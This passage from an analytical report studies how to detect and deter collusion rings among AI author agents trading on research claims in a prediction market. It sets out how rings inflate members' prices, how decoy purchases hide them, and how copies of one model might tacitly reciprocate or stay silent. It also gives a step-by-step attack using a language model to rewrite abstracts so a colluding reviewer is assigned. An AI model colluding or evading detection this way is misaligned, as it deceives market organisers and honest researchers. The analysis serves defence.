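5. When claims settle, check whether the group's purchases of each other's claims made or lost money.

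In a hypothetical field of 41 author agents, each agent publishes one claim a round for 50 rounds and buys contracts on ten of the other 40 claims published that round. If agent A ignores who wrote each claim, it has a 25% chance of buying any particular one, so it should buy about 12 or 13 of agent B's 50 claims.

Suppose A buys 20 of B's claims. The chance of that many or more is about 1.4%, but the field has 1,640 possible arrows, so about 23 of them would be at least that heavy without collusion. If A buys 30, the chance is about one in six million, and luck is no longer a reasonable explanation.

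Suppose six agents form a ring, and each buys contracts on the 30 weakest claims of every partner. After ten rounds, they would have bought about 180 of each other's claims, compared with an expected 75. Even among the roughly 4.5 million possible groups of six from 41 agents, such a group would almost never arise by chance.

The difficulty is choosing the right field. Suppose A and B both belong to a speciality of 11 agents, and A makes 300 of its 500 purchases on the other ten agents' claims because it understands their method. The baseline for B then rises to 30, which is the number A bought from B. If the organiser draws the field too broadly, the test will flag specialists as colluders, but if the field is too narrow, the ring becomes a field of its own and the test misses it. The organiser should therefore sort claims by their content, using data and methods as a guide, and not by who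 trades with whom.

A ring can also raise its own baseline if the organiser allows for popular authors by counting the purchases each author's claims attract. In this example, the ring's purchases would lift the expected weight of the arrow from A to B from 12.5 to about 14.8. The effect is small here but grows with the ring, so the organiser should leave out purchases by suspected partners when measuring popularity.

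Kamat's approach, which links traders who buy the same claims, would separate the ring less clearly. Two honest agents in this field would buy about 122 of the same claims by chance, while two ring members would buy about 190, roughly one and a half times as many. A's purchases of B's claims, by comparison, are 2.4 times the expected number.

### Decoys and settled outcomes

Ring members could try to hide by buying other people's claims as well. A reviewer who bids on decoy papers risks being assigned those instead of the partner's. In an LMSR market the risk is small. If A buys one contract on each of the 1,400 claims by outsiders that it had skipped, and prices are accurate, it expects to lose less than 2 credits in total. A has then bought 1,900 of the 2,000 available claims, which raises the expected number of purchases from B to 47.5 and makes A's actual 30 look unusually low.

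Counting contracts instead of claims would expose the decoys, since a ring member in the earlier example buys about 45 contracts on each partner's claim. But 45 contracts on one claim are not independent choices, so the simple chance calculation no longer works. The organiser could instead shuffle the authors' names among claims in the same field many times and see how often an arrow this heavy appears.

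Decoys can't easily disguise the evidence from settled claims. The ring's members bought contracts on 180 of each other's claims, each with a 30% chance of holding up, and paid an average of 56 cents a contract. To break even, they would need about 101 claims to be confirmed, but they can expect only 54. If every claim is settled, a shortfall that large could not be bad luck.

If only one claim in ten is settled, the organiser sees 18 results. The ring would need about ten confirmations to break even and might get five. A group of honest buyers whose claims each had a 56% chance of being confirmed would get five or fewer about 1.5% of the time. That result could support other evidence, but it isn't enough to convict anyone, especially if the organiser is checking many groups. So this check is weakest where few claims are settled, which is also where rings are most profitable.

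Outcomes can also clear traders who all buy the same side because they know something others don't. Such a group may look like a ring on the graph, but it should make money on its purchases, whereas a ring should lose money. According to *ForesightFlow* (2026), Mitts and Ofir screened more than 210,000 account-market pairs on Polymarket and estimated that traders had made about $143 million in anomalous profits in two years.

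The organiser would need an experiment like the one on favour trading described earlier to distinguish a ring from copies of one model that overrate work in their own style. Outcomes can't be used to distinguish them, because members of either group would lose money on each other's claims.

### How many alarms would be right

Suppose a market has 10,000 author agents and 1% of them, or 100, belong to rings. A test catches 90% of ring members and wrongly flags 5% of honest agents. It will flag 90 ring members and 495 honest agents, so only about 15% of the agents it flags belong to rings. The share is this low because honest agents outnumber ring members 99 to 1.

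The result depends heavily on how common rings are, which nobody knows for claims markets. The last column of the table shows the result if the organiser acts only when a second test also flags the agent, assuming that the second test has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently.

| Share of agents in rings | Alarms that are right, one test | Alarms that are right, both tests agree |
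|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |

Requiring both tests also catches fewer ring members, 81% instead of 90%. The purchase graph and the settled outcomes are not fully independent, because honest copies that share a misjudgement can fail both tests. If most of the honest agents that the graph flags are such copies, the second test will clear few of them, and the true figures will be closer to those for a single test.

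A stricter threshold can help more than a second test if the organiser has enough data. If rings make up 1% of cases and the catch rate is the same 90%, half of the alarms are correct once the false-positive rate falls to about 0.9%. The false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.1% for nine in ten alarms to be correct.

An organiser would have to run a test on about 3,000 agents known to be honest, without a single false alarm, to be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Journals and conferences cannot assemble 3,000 researchers they know to be honest. The organiser of a claims market could come closer by running its own author agents in a simulated market, with no outside reward and no chance to communicate, and by planting rings among them, as Jecmen and colleagues did. The resulting error rates would apply to the real market only if its agents behaved like the simulated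 ones.

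## Pay and settlement rules that make mutual support costly

A detection test deters a ring only if an alarm costs the ring money. Other rules make a ring less profitable without identifying its members, either by reducing what an author gains from a high price or by increasing what the ring loses on its trades. In the standard example (b = 100), pushing a price from 30 to 80 cents gains the author 10 credits. The ring loses 58 credits on average if testers check every claim, but only 5.8 if they check one in ten and the market refunds trades on the rest.

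### Paying authors for results

If authors earn money only when a test confirms their claims, a high price alone earns them nothing. But honest authors then face long waits and uncertain pay. In the standard example, an honest author whose claim trades at 30 cents earns 6 credits from that price. If testers check one claim in ten, the organiser has to offer 200 credits per confirmed claim to match that pay on average. An author whose claims each have a 30% chance of holding up is then paid for only 3% of them on average, and has a 22% chance of earning nothing from 50 claims. A company with thousands of author agents can absorb that risk more easily than a small laboratory. A flat fee for untested claims would help, but authors could submit many low-effort claims to collect it.

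Authors who need confirmations also have a reason to write claims that are almost certainly true. Tomašev and colleagues would counter this with a premium for ideas that challenge the scientific consensus, paid only if experiments later support them. The organiser would need to measure how surprising an idea was. If it treated a low market price as a sign of surprise, a ring could profit by bidding down its members' claims before the test.

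The price can also matter by influencing which claims get tested, as in the Google DeepMind design. Suppose an author earns a royalty if an experiment confirms their claim, and the claim has some chance of being tested at a price of 80 cents but none at 30 cents. The ring can collect the royalty or lose money on its contracts only if the test takes place, so the chance of a test doesn't affect whether raising the price is profitable. It is profitable whenever the royalty exceeds 194 credits, which is the expected loss of 58 divided by the 30% chance of success. The rights to a valuable discovery could be worth far more, so the stakes in the market would have to grow with the royalty to deter the ring.

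### Testing a sample and multiplying the stakes

Organisers who can't afford to test every claim might test only those with the highest prices. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues show how such a rule can reward manipulation. A manager runs one market on whether developer A would finish a project on time and another on developer B. She hires whoever has the higher price and cancels the other market. The prices are 60% for A and 80% for B, and an expert believes they should be 70% and 80%. If he trades honestly, the manager hires B and he earns nothing, because he left B's price unchanged. If he pushes B's price below 70%, she hires A and he is paid for what he knows about A. Similarly, a trader with information about one research claim could gain by pushing down the price of a competing claim so that the first is tested instead.

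*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) proves that strict incentives for honesty require every option to have some chance of being chosen. Honest forecasts then pay best if each score is divided by the chance that its option is chosen. The paper compares the decision maker to an overworked teaching assistant who grades one question per exam. Students will prepare evenly only if she might grade any question and gives more weight to the ones she rarely grades.

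For a claims market, this means multiplying the stakes on tested claims by 1/s, as the organisers of the 2024 replication market did for their two random picks. If one claim in ten is tested, this raises the ring's expected loss from 5.8 credits back to 58 and lowers its most profitable price from about 71 cents to about 35.

The market can collect the money in two ways. It can refund trades on untested claims and multiply gains and losses on tested ones by ten, which means the ring has to put up 1,253 credits instead of 125. In the other method, which Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) propose in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, the market sells contracts at the ordinary price, refunds nothing, and pays ten credits instead of one for each winning contract. They prove that both methods give traders the same expected result. The table shows the ring's gains and losses in credits.

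| What happens to the claim | Chance | Refunds and tenfold stakes | No refunds and tenfold payouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tests it | 90% | 0 | −125 |
| A test confirms it | 3% | +981 | +2,108 |
| A test refutes it | 7% | −1,253 | −125 |
| Average | | −58 | −58 |

Under Wang and Pfeiffer's method, nobody can lose more than they paid, but a ring with 1,000 credits could make only seven pushes before it ran short of cash, unless one of them paid off. Honest traders face similar odds. A sceptic who bets the price back down to 30 cents pays 98 credits, wins only 7% of the time, and makes an average profit of 58 credits. Under the refund method, she has to put up 981 credits for the same average profit. Both methods give her ten times as much reason to study the claim as ordinary stakes would, but she has to tolerate frequent losses under the first or have a lot of capital under the second.

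The sponsor also takes on more risk. With refunds, its maximum loss on a tested claim rises from 69 to 693 credits. If it draws exactly 100 of 1,000 claims, it can lose at most 69,315 credits in total, the same as if it had tested all 1,000 at ordinary stakes. Without refunds, the sponsor can't know its maximum loss in advance, because traders can buy any number of contracts that pay tenfold. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on part of this liability. To cover the ring's purchase, an insurer would receive 125 credits and pay 1,253 if testers checked the claim. That would only break even on average, so the insurer would also charge a fee, which traders or the sponsor would have to pay.

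The organiser can choose each claim's chance of being tested after seeing the final prices, so it can test mostly promising claims. Every claim must have some chance of a test, and the organiser must calculate payouts using the chance each claim actually had. If it leaves the stakes unscaled, traders must not be able to influence the lottery. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, warns that if they could, they would lie only where an audit was unlikely, and suggests drawing the lottery from a public source of random numbers.

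These results do not show that scaled stakes stop a ring. The developer model leaves out payoffs from outside the market, and the 2014 article assumes that experts don't care which option the decision maker chooses. Author agents care a great deal about that choice, and they still profit from pushing a price slightly when stakes are scaled.

### Protecting the test

Multiplying the stakes also gives a ring more reason to corrupt the test. In the standard example, turning a refutation into a confirmation is worth 223 credits to the ring at ordinary stakes and 2,234 at tenfold stakes. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (2016) considers using trading fees to pay the people who decide the outcome. More trading or a higher fee makes it easier to keep these people honest, but a larger stake of their own in the market makes it harder.

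Della Penna models this trade-off for an adviser whose pay depends on a verdict and who also has an outside interest in what the organiser decides. Let m be how much more the adviser earns from honesty than from lying when the verdict is independent, and L the most that pay can vary with the verdict. D is the most the adviser could gain outside the scheme by lying. The leakage, ε, measures how far the verdict's probabilities can differ from those of an independent one, because of the adviser's own report or a bias the adviser can play to. If the organiser multiplies the pay by c, honesty is sure to be best when:

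c · (m − 2Lε) > D

Suppose m is 0.2, L is 1 and D is 10. With a leakage of 5 percentage points, honesty is best once c exceeds 100. With a leakage of 10 points, the bracket is zero and no multiplier guarantees honesty. Above 10 points, higher pay can make lying more profitable.

Using an independent verdict for a random share of cases reduces the leakage. With a leakage of 10 points, just over half of the cases need an independent verdict if pay is multiplied by 100, and just over 5% if it is multiplied by 1,000. Higher pay can therefore reduce the number of independent verdicts an organiser needs, but cannot remove the need for them. Della Penna does not claim to solve collusion, and a ring could have more influence on a verdict than any of its members acting alone.

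Another option is to run a cheaper check on every claim. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes that traders forecast a substitute for the real outcome. This is an alternative to random choice, where small probabilities make traders' rewards vary widely and expose the sponsor to large losses. Della Penna lists independent audits and withheld benchmarks as possible substitutes.

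Suppose an automated audit passes 90% of sound claims and 15% of unsound ones. A claim with a 30% chance of being sound then has a 37.5% chance of passing. Pushing its price from 37.5 to 80 cents would cost the ring 43 credits on average, for an outside reward of 8.5. The organiser would not need to multiply the stakes. The ring would probably respond by writing claims that pass the audit whether or not they are true, so an organiser would still need some full tests to find out how often that happened.

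### More liquidity and rewards for corrections

In a market that refunds untested claims, a tenfold increase in liquidity (b) has exactly the same effect as multiplying the stakes by ten. But the organiser has to choose b before trading starts, whereas it can set the multiplier for each claim at the end.

A smaller increase in b can make the largest pushes unprofitable. With one claim in ten tested, a push to 80 cents loses money once b exceeds about 172. Raising b from 100 to 172 increases the sponsor's maximum loss from 69 to 119 credits per claim. The ring's most profitable push would then be to about 58 cents, for a net gain of 2.9 credits, compared with at most 4.6 when b is 100.

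More liquidity also makes it harder for honest traders with little money to move a price. Someone with 100 credits can raise a price from 50 to 82 cents when the liquidity parameter b is 100, but only to 55 cents when b is 1,000. If the best-informed traders are small laboratories, prices in a very liquid market may barely reflect what they know.

The sponsor could deter collusion more on the same budget by changing the scoring rule. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) gives the maximum loss for a market with two outcomes as b · ln 2 under the logarithmic rule and b/2 under the quadratic rule. If the sponsor sets the maximum loss at 69 credits under either rule and testers check every claim, a push from 30 to 80 cents costs the ring 69 credits under the quadratic rule and 58 under the logarithmic rule. But a push from 30 to 99 cents costs 132 credits under the quadratic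 rule and 262 under the logarithmic rule. The quadratic rule would therefore suit a market where authors gain little from prices above about 90 cents.

Traders can also supply liquidity themselves. *Designing Information Markets for Decision Making* (2005) concludes that basing a decision on a market's price will typically make the market more liquid. But in a market for research claims, basing decisions on the price may give authors a reason to inflate it.

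If an organiser rewards people who correct prices, instead of making all trades larger, a ring can profit by creating errors and then correcting them. Suppose the organiser adds 50% to the profit of anyone who bets against a claim that later fails. One ring member could push a price from 30 to 80 cents and another could push it back. Their trades cancel, but the bonus earns them 4.4 credits on average when testers check one claim in ten, and they could do this repeatedly on the same claim.

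Paying for evidence would be safer. *Evidence Markets* (2026) modifies the LMSR so that the liquidity parameter changes when a trader submits evidence that improves the quality of what the market already has. An organiser could use a similar rule to let a sceptic who had rerun an analysis trade at higher stakes than someone with only an opinion. Somebody still has to judge the evidence, and Della Penna lists manipulating the judge and withholding evidence among the risks. A ring could also split one useful analysis into several submissions to collect the benefit more than once.

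### Deposits that authors can lose

Scaled stakes and liquidity affect everyone who trades. A forfeit is aimed at suspected colluders, but it also hits honest authors whom the detection test flags by mistake. Let G be a member's gain from the ring between two checks, d the chance that a check catches a ring member, and f the chance that it flags an honest author. An author who leaves the ring still risks a false alarm, so leaving is the better choice only if the forfeit, F, satisfies:

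F ≥ G/(d − f)

A member of the standard ring gains about 42 credits over ten rounds if every round counts equally. The table shows the forfeit, in credits, needed when checks happen every ten rounds, and its cost to the average honest author.

| Ring members caught | Honest authors flagged | Forfeit needed | Average cost to an honest author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 47 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 5% | 49 | 2.5 |
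| 50% | 5% | 93 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 5% | 840 | 42 |

Honest authors earn about 60 credits in ten rounds, so a fairly accurate test costs them little on average. With a poor test, false alarms cost them as much as ring members gain from colluding. The cost also falls unevenly, which the averages don't show. If 1% of agents belong to rings and the test has the error rates in the second row, about 85% of the forfeited money would come from honest authors, so an organiser who kept it would profit from wrongly penalising them.

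The organiser needs to collect the deposits in advance, because an owner can abandon a flagged agent and register another. Tomašev and colleagues propose this kind of deposit for laboratories that sell records of failed experiments. The deposit grows with the price the laboratory asks, and the laboratory loses it if an audit shows that the data were fake or mass-produced. They acknowledge that this favours wealthy institutions, which can afford to leave money locked up for long periods.

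A failed test alone does not justify a forfeit, because someone who honestly buys a claim at its correct price of 80 cents will see it fail one time in five. Della Penna similarly objects to penalising people whenever two verdicts disagree, since verdicts can differ by chance, and suggests repeated comparisons or records of how the organiser reached each verdict. For a ring, the earlier check on losses across many settled claims serves the same purpose.

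Rings could respond by hiring buyers who have nothing at stake beyond their own deposits. Forfeits also give rivals more reason to frame an author by bidding up the author's claims, at an expected cost of 5.8 credits a claim with refunds. Taking deposits only from the buyers would prevent this but let authors keep the gains from support they arranged. The organiser could instead cancel any reward from suspect purchases but not fine the author.

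### Rewards for exposing a ring

Ring members know things that the trading record does not show. Competition authorities get similar information about cartels through leniency programmes, which let the first member who reports the cartel escape some or all of the punishment. A market for research claims could return the first informant's deposit and add a reward.

Reporting the ring must be worth more to a member than staying in it. In the standard example, a member who gives each round 0.9 times the weight of the one before values membership at about 42 credits. The member could accept support one last time, worth 10 credits, and then report the others, so any reward above about 32 credits makes reporting more attractive. A more patient member, with a weight of 0.98, would need a reward of about 200 credits. In a ring of six, the other five members would each forfeit 49 credits, about 245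 in total, which is enough to pay either reward.

The reward for reporting a ring should always be less than the other members lose. Otherwise, authors could form a ring just to report it and share the proceeds. An informant could also fabricate a conversation with an honest competitor, so the organiser needs evidence that is hard to fake, such as purchases announced in advance or messages confirmed by another member's records.

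Leniency could help the junior researchers Littman described, who may stay in a ring because they fear its senior members. It could also make a ring more stable, because a member who gave support and got none back could threaten to report the other partner. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether members can report anonymously and keep working afterwards.

Leniency for members who report their ring works less well when author agents have learned to return each other's support without agreeing to do so. These agents have no agreement to reveal, and their owners may not know that anything is wrong. Leniency also relies on each member fearing that another will report first, but copies of one model facing the same choice may all stay silent. Nobody has tested either possibility.

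### A proposed market for reviews and replications

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang et al., November 2026) proposes a market that combines several of these ideas. Papers would enter a public record, and authors would list their important claims and ways to test them. Independent contributors could earn rewards for reproducing a result, finding a decisive counterexample or documenting a correction. Confirmations and refutations would have to meet the same standard of evidence. A separate forecasting system would estimate which claims most need checking and help direct a replication budget. Its prices would not be used to certify claims or as the sole basis for accepting papers.

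The proposal would remove much of a ring's motive, because authors would gain recognition from tests instead of prices. Liu and colleagues also want forecasters and testers to be separate, adjudicators to be independent, and everyone to disclose their interests. Expert reviewers would still judge claims that no test can settle soon.

Prices would still influence which claims get tested. If the forecasting system sent most tests to claims priced near 50 cents, authors with weak claims could push their prices far above that to avoid a test. If a claim had a 2% chance of being tested, pushing it from 30 to 95 cents would cost a ring an average of only 3 credits if the market refunded untested trades, but 150 if it scaled payouts by the actual chance of a test.

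Liu and colleagues did not simulate this market. Their model is about authors and reviewers, and has no traders, prices or rings. Authors choose between exploratory research and work designed to get accepted, while reviewers choose between careful assessment and cheap signals of quality. Let x be the share of authors who aim for acceptance and y the share of reviews that rely on cheap signals. With the paper's illustrative numbers, where an acceptance is worth 1, the advantages of these strategies over the alternatives are:

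authors: −0.1 + 0.4y

reviewers: −0.2 + 0.4x

Authors therefore prefer to aim for acceptance once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial, and reviewers prefer signals that take little effort to check once more than half of authors aim for acceptance. Each choice encourages the other, so the community ends up with either both exploration and careful review or neither. In the example, accepted work is worth 40% less without exploration and careful review, even though the number of accepted papers is the same.

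In the model, a small reform can fail. Once superficial review has taken over, careful audits reliably reverse it only if they cover more than 75% of submissions, and a reward for careful reviewing has to exceed 0.2. When 80% of authors and reviewers started with the bad strategies, a reward of 0.3 had a lasting effect if it stayed in place for at least 43 units of the model's time.

These thresholds depend on invented payoffs, so they aren't suitable targets for a real market. The model also assumes that people respond only to their own rewards. If a superficial reviewer also received a favour worth 0.1 from the author, the reward needed for careful reviewing would rise from 0.2 to 0.3. This extension treats the favour as fixed and leaves open whether authors would keep providing it.

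### Combining the rules

Several of these rules work better together. Suppose the organiser cuts the reward for a high price from 20 to 5 credits per unit and makes up the difference by paying 150 credits for each confirmed claim. It also tests a random tenth of claims, regardless of price, and uses Wang and Pfeiffer's tenfold payouts. The ring then does best by raising a price from 30 to 31 cents, which earns it less than a tenth of a credit.

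A trading fee can remove even that gain, because it is proportional to what the ring spends and so makes even the smallest price increase costly. A fee rate of at least the reward per unit of price divided by b (5% here) makes it unprofitable to bid any claim above its honest price. The revenue could help pay for independent tests.

The fee would discourage honest traders far more without the tenfold payouts. With those payouts, traders who think a claim has an 80% chance of holding up would stop buying at about 76 cents. If the market refunded untested trades at ordinary stakes and kept the fee, they would stop at 53 cents, because the fee would be the same but their expected profit would be a tenth as large.

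This combination fails if the ring can influence the tests, or if the reward has a cut-off. If every claim that reaches 60 cents earned a grant of 10 credits, it would still cost the ring only about a third of a credit, including the fee, to push a claim from 58 to 60 cents. A funder that needs to choose between claims could use a lottery in which the chance of a grant rises gradually with the price.

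The experiments described earlier tested scaled payouts on people with no outside reward, and fines on AI agents that ran competing firms. No known experiment has tested outcome-based pay, correction subsidies, forfeits or leniency, alone or in combination, on authors who can trade favours. Nor has anyone tested whether honest traders would stay in a market where most of their correct bets lose money because nobody checks the claims.

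## Limits on who may support whose claims

Most of the pay and settlement rules work the same way whoever buys a claim. An organiser can also make rules about the buyers, by excluding an author's associates, choosing buyers at random or giving less weight to purchases by connected buyers. Conferences have tried several such rules on reviewers and measured how much worse the matches between reviewers and papers became. It is much harder to measure how much collusion the rules prevented, because nobody knows who would have colluded without them.

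### Bans on trading with associates

The simplest rule forbids an author agent from buying its own claims, claims by agents with the same owner, and claims by recent co-authors. It covers only the ties that an organiser knows about, so the detection tests have to find undeclared ones. The rule also excludes some of the best-informed buyers. An organiser could still let recent co-authors bet against a claim, since they may know its faults. The claim's own author should not bet either way, because it could write a bad claim and profit from betting against it.

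Penalties can also extend to co-authors. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warn in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that if a paper's authors collude over reviews, the machine learning conference ICML may reject every paper by any of them. This gives co-authors a reason to watch each other, but it also punishes bystanders, such as a group leader who could lose all their submissions without having known about the collusion.

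Ring members need not be co-authors, so an organiser might also bar B from buying A's claim if A has already bought B's. Three authors can easily get around this rule. If A buys B's claim, B buys C's and C buys A's, everyone gives and receives support, but no two of them buy each other's claims.

People can think of bidding in a circle without much help. Jecmen, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review*, put students into small groups and asked them to bid for each other's papers at an imaginary conference. The students knew that the organisers would look for suspicious bids. Four of the 31 students in this phase used a circle, in which each member bid for just one other member's paper.

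The ban does force a ring to grow. With a limit of 45 contracts per trader, the ring of six can no longer push every member's price from 30 to 80 cents. It needs at least 11 members, arranged in the circle described earlier. If the organiser also bans circles of three, 16 members are enough, with each buying from the next five.

Banning short circles only slightly worsens the match between reviewers and papers. Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein (2021), in *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible*, used the papers submitted to ICLR in 2018 and treated their authors as the reviewers. With 900 papers, the assignment with the best matches put 32% of reviewers in a direct exchange and 55% in a circle of four or fewer, although nobody was colluding. Removing the direct exchanges lowered the total match score by at most 0.8% on average. Finding the best assignment without short circles is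 NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case, but a faster approximate method removed all circles of up to four and lowered the score by about 3.3%.

A small market could lose more. In the detection example with 41 honest agents, each agent buys ten of the other 40 claims in a round. Each author an agent supports has a 25% chance of also buying that agent's claim, so 94% of agents take part in at least one direct exchange per round. Cancelling one purchase in each exchange would block an eighth of all purchases.

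If the ban covers only the current round, B can return A's favour in the next one. If it covers all earlier rounds, almost every pair of honest agents will soon be unable to trade in one direction. Boehmer and colleagues note that colluders can also spread a circle over several venues.

### Choosing buyers at random

Reviewers' bids strongly influence which papers they review. At AAAI 2021, a large AI conference, reviewers had bid for 77% of the papers they received, and the organisers estimated that about four in five of these matches might not have happened without the bids.

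In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) limit this influence by capping the chance that any reviewer gets any particular paper. Their algorithm finds the probabilities that give the best expected matches under the cap, then uses them to draw an assignment at random. The cap holds no matter how dishonestly a reviewer bids. In their simulation of the ordinary system, the reviewer who was the eighth-best match for a paper never got it without bidding, but could guarantee getting it by bidding dishonestly. A 50% cap lowered that reviewer's chance from 100% to 50% and kept 90.8% of the best possible match score.

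The algorithm can also keep members of a known group from reviewing the same paper. This restriction caused no further loss when the researchers split the reviewers into random groups of 15. The general version, with separate limits for arbitrary pairs of reviewers, is NP-hard.

The table compares the reported losses. A match score uses information such as reviewers' past writing and bids to estimate how well they fit the papers they are assigned, so it is only an indirect measure of review quality.

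| Rule | Data | Loss in total match score |
|---|---|---|
| No direct exchanges | AAAI 2021 | 0.01% |
| No direct exchanges | ICLR 2018 papers, all reviewers also authors | at most 0.8% |
| No circles of up to four, fast method | Same | about 3.3% |
| No two reviewers of a paper from the same region | AAAI 2021 | 0.85% |
| No match with a chance above 50% | ICLR 2018 papers | 9.2% |

The AAAI figures come from *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment*, in which Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2022) compare seven defences. They explain that nobody can yet rank the defences on a single scale because each assumes something different about what colluders can do, some optimise different scores, and honest reviewers may bid differently under different rules.

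The less demanding rules also leave large gaps. The regional rule assumes that colluders live near each other, which hardly applies to author agents that can exchange messages from anywhere. AAAI also required a minimum number of bids from each reviewer, but a colluder can meet the quota by bidding on papers they are unlikely to be assigned. A market that required traders to buy a wide range of claims would have the same weakness, because decoy purchases cost little.

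A claims market could hold a lottery and let each trader buy contracts only on the claims they draw. The next table applies this rule to the ring of six, assuming that one claim in ten is settled and the rest are refunded. Each partner who draws a claim buys about 45 contracts on it. All figures are averages, and all except the price are in credits.

| Chance that each partner may buy | Final price | Author's outside reward | Ring's expected loss | Net gain |
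|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.1 | less than 0.1 | 0.1 |

A 50% cap reduces the ring's net gain by only about a sixth, because it mostly prevents the late, expensive purchases. Giving each partner only a small chance of drawing a given claim works much better, and this happens naturally in a large market. If 1,000 agents each draw ten claims, a given partner gets a given claim about 1% of the time.

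The lottery also depends on the position limit. Without one, any partner who draws the claim can push the price up alone. If each of the five partners has a 25% chance of drawing it, at least one will do so 76% of the time.

Random draws keep out sceptics too. If only four agents in the field can tell that a claim is weak, and each has a 25% chance of drawing it, there is a 32% chance that none of them can trade on it. The organiser could apply the lottery only to people buying "confirmed" contracts and let anyone bet against a claim. But rivals could then push down the price of a good claim while the lottery kept most of its informed supporters from buying. A similar tactic in peer review, called torpedo reviewing, is to seek out a paper in order to reject it.

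### Colluders who write to fit the reviewer

Some conferences have stopped using bids and match reviewers to papers by comparing texts. *Making Paper Reviewing Robust to Bid Manipulation Attacks* (2021) keeps the bids but uses them to train a system that predicts bids from features such as text similarity and subject area. The system assigns papers by its predictions, so a bid that is unusual for a reviewer has little effect. In experiments on synthetic data, it resisted manipulation even by several colluders who knew how it worked.

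One drawback is that honest reviewers gain little by bidding. When Jecmen and colleagues tested 1,000 reviewers, more than half received exactly the same papers under this system whether they bid or not.

A more serious problem is that colluders can change the texts. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024), in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, tested this with 7,900 reviewers from NeurIPS 2023, another large machine learning conference. The matching software turns each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The attack has two steps:

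1. The reviewer deletes every past paper from their profile except the one most like the partner's submission. Many conferences allow this, so that reviewers can show their current interests.
2. The author rewrites the abstract. A language model adds a background sentence on a theme from the reviewer's paper, then works in up to ten of its keywords.

In one case, the author's paper was about models that combine text and images, and the reviewer's was about robots that find objects. Mentioning robot navigation as a motivating example raised the reviewer from 101st place to first. Keywords can also be used in a different sense, as when an abstract uses the mathematical term "manifold" to mean "many times over".

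| Reviewer's original rank for the paper | Reached the top five after the attack |
|---|---|
| 20th | 98% |
| 101st | 93% |
| 501st | 83% |
| 1,001st | 67% |

A colluder who ranks in the top five for a paper has a good chance of being assigned to it, because most papers get three to six reviewers. The assignment is not guaranteed, since the organisers must also balance workloads and respect conflicts of interest. The first step alone moved 41% of reviewers from 101st place into the top five.

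Human readers are a weak safeguard. In a trial with 116 responses, people complained more often about the manipulated abstracts, but they also complained about many unmanipulated ones, so a colluding author could plausibly blame such complaints on clumsy writing.

Stricter profile requirements help more. In *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, a short report on the same study, Hsieh and colleagues found that colluders' success rate fell to 19% when reviewers had to keep ten past papers in their profiles. The rate was also lower when similarity was averaged over a reviewer's papers (32%) than when only the closest paper counted (49%). The platform that manages many of these conferences has since added safeguards, and at least one major conference has used them.

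A claims market that assigned traders by expertise would face the same attack. Author agents would be well equipped to carry it out, since they could generate hundreds of versions of a claim to find one that matched a partner's expertise. Assigning traders completely at random would prevent this attack because the claim's text would have no effect, but it would also ignore expertise. Capping the probability of each match is a compromise, since colluders could raise their chance of being matched only up to the cap.

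### Counting connected support for less

An organiser could let connected authors support each other but give their support less weight. Designers of public funding schemes have worked on this for quadratic funding, in which a sponsor's match favours projects with many donors. If donor i gives cᵢ, the project receives (Σ√cᵢ)² in total, so five donors who give 1 credit each raise 25 credits, 5 of their own and 20 from the match. Each pair of donors adds 2√(cᵢcⱼ) to the match, which is 2 credits here. A ring can collect the match by having each member give a little to every other member's project.

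Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed limiting what each pair can generate. His pairwise-bounded rule multiplies the match from donors i and j by:

kᵢⱼ = M / (M + the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over all projects)

The organiser chooses M. The more often two donors give to the same projects, the smaller k becomes, and their total match always stays below 2M.

Joel Miller, Glen Weyl and Leon Erichsen start instead from groups that the organiser knows about, such as employers or communities. In a simple form of their cluster-based rule, the project receives:

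(Σ over groups of √(Σ over the group's members of cᵢ/Tᵢ))²

Tᵢ is the number of groups that donor i belongs to. The rule adds up the gifts within each group before taking the square root, so a group counts roughly as one large donor.

The table shows the match for a project with five donors who each give 1 credit, with M = 1. In both rings, members give the same amount to every partner they support.

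| Donors | Ordinary match | Pairwise-bounded | Cluster-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers who share only this project | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Ring of six, all in one known group | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Circle of 11, all in one known group | 20 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Ring of six whose ties nobody knows | 20 | 4 | 20 |

Buterin's rule needs only the donation records, and it detects the circle that a ban on direct exchange would miss, because neighbours in the circle support many of the same people. But it treats five sincere admirers of the same four projects the same as the ring. The cluster-based rule doesn't penalise admirers who come from different groups, but it fails completely if the organiser doesn't know the groups.

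Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has used versions of both rules in live funding rounds. Comparing payouts with and without a discount shows which projects received less money because of it, but cannot measure how much collusion the discount stopped unless someone knows which donors colluded.

### Prices with connected purchases removed

An LMSR price depends on how many contracts traders buy, regardless of how many traders there are, so these formulas don't carry over directly. The organiser could, however, pay authors according to an adjusted price that leaves out purchases by connected traders. Everyone would still trade at the ordinary price. Let p be the ordinary price, p* the adjusted price, and N the number of "confirmed" contracts that connected traders hold, minus their "not confirmed" contracts. Then:

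ln(p*/(1 − p*)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) − N/b

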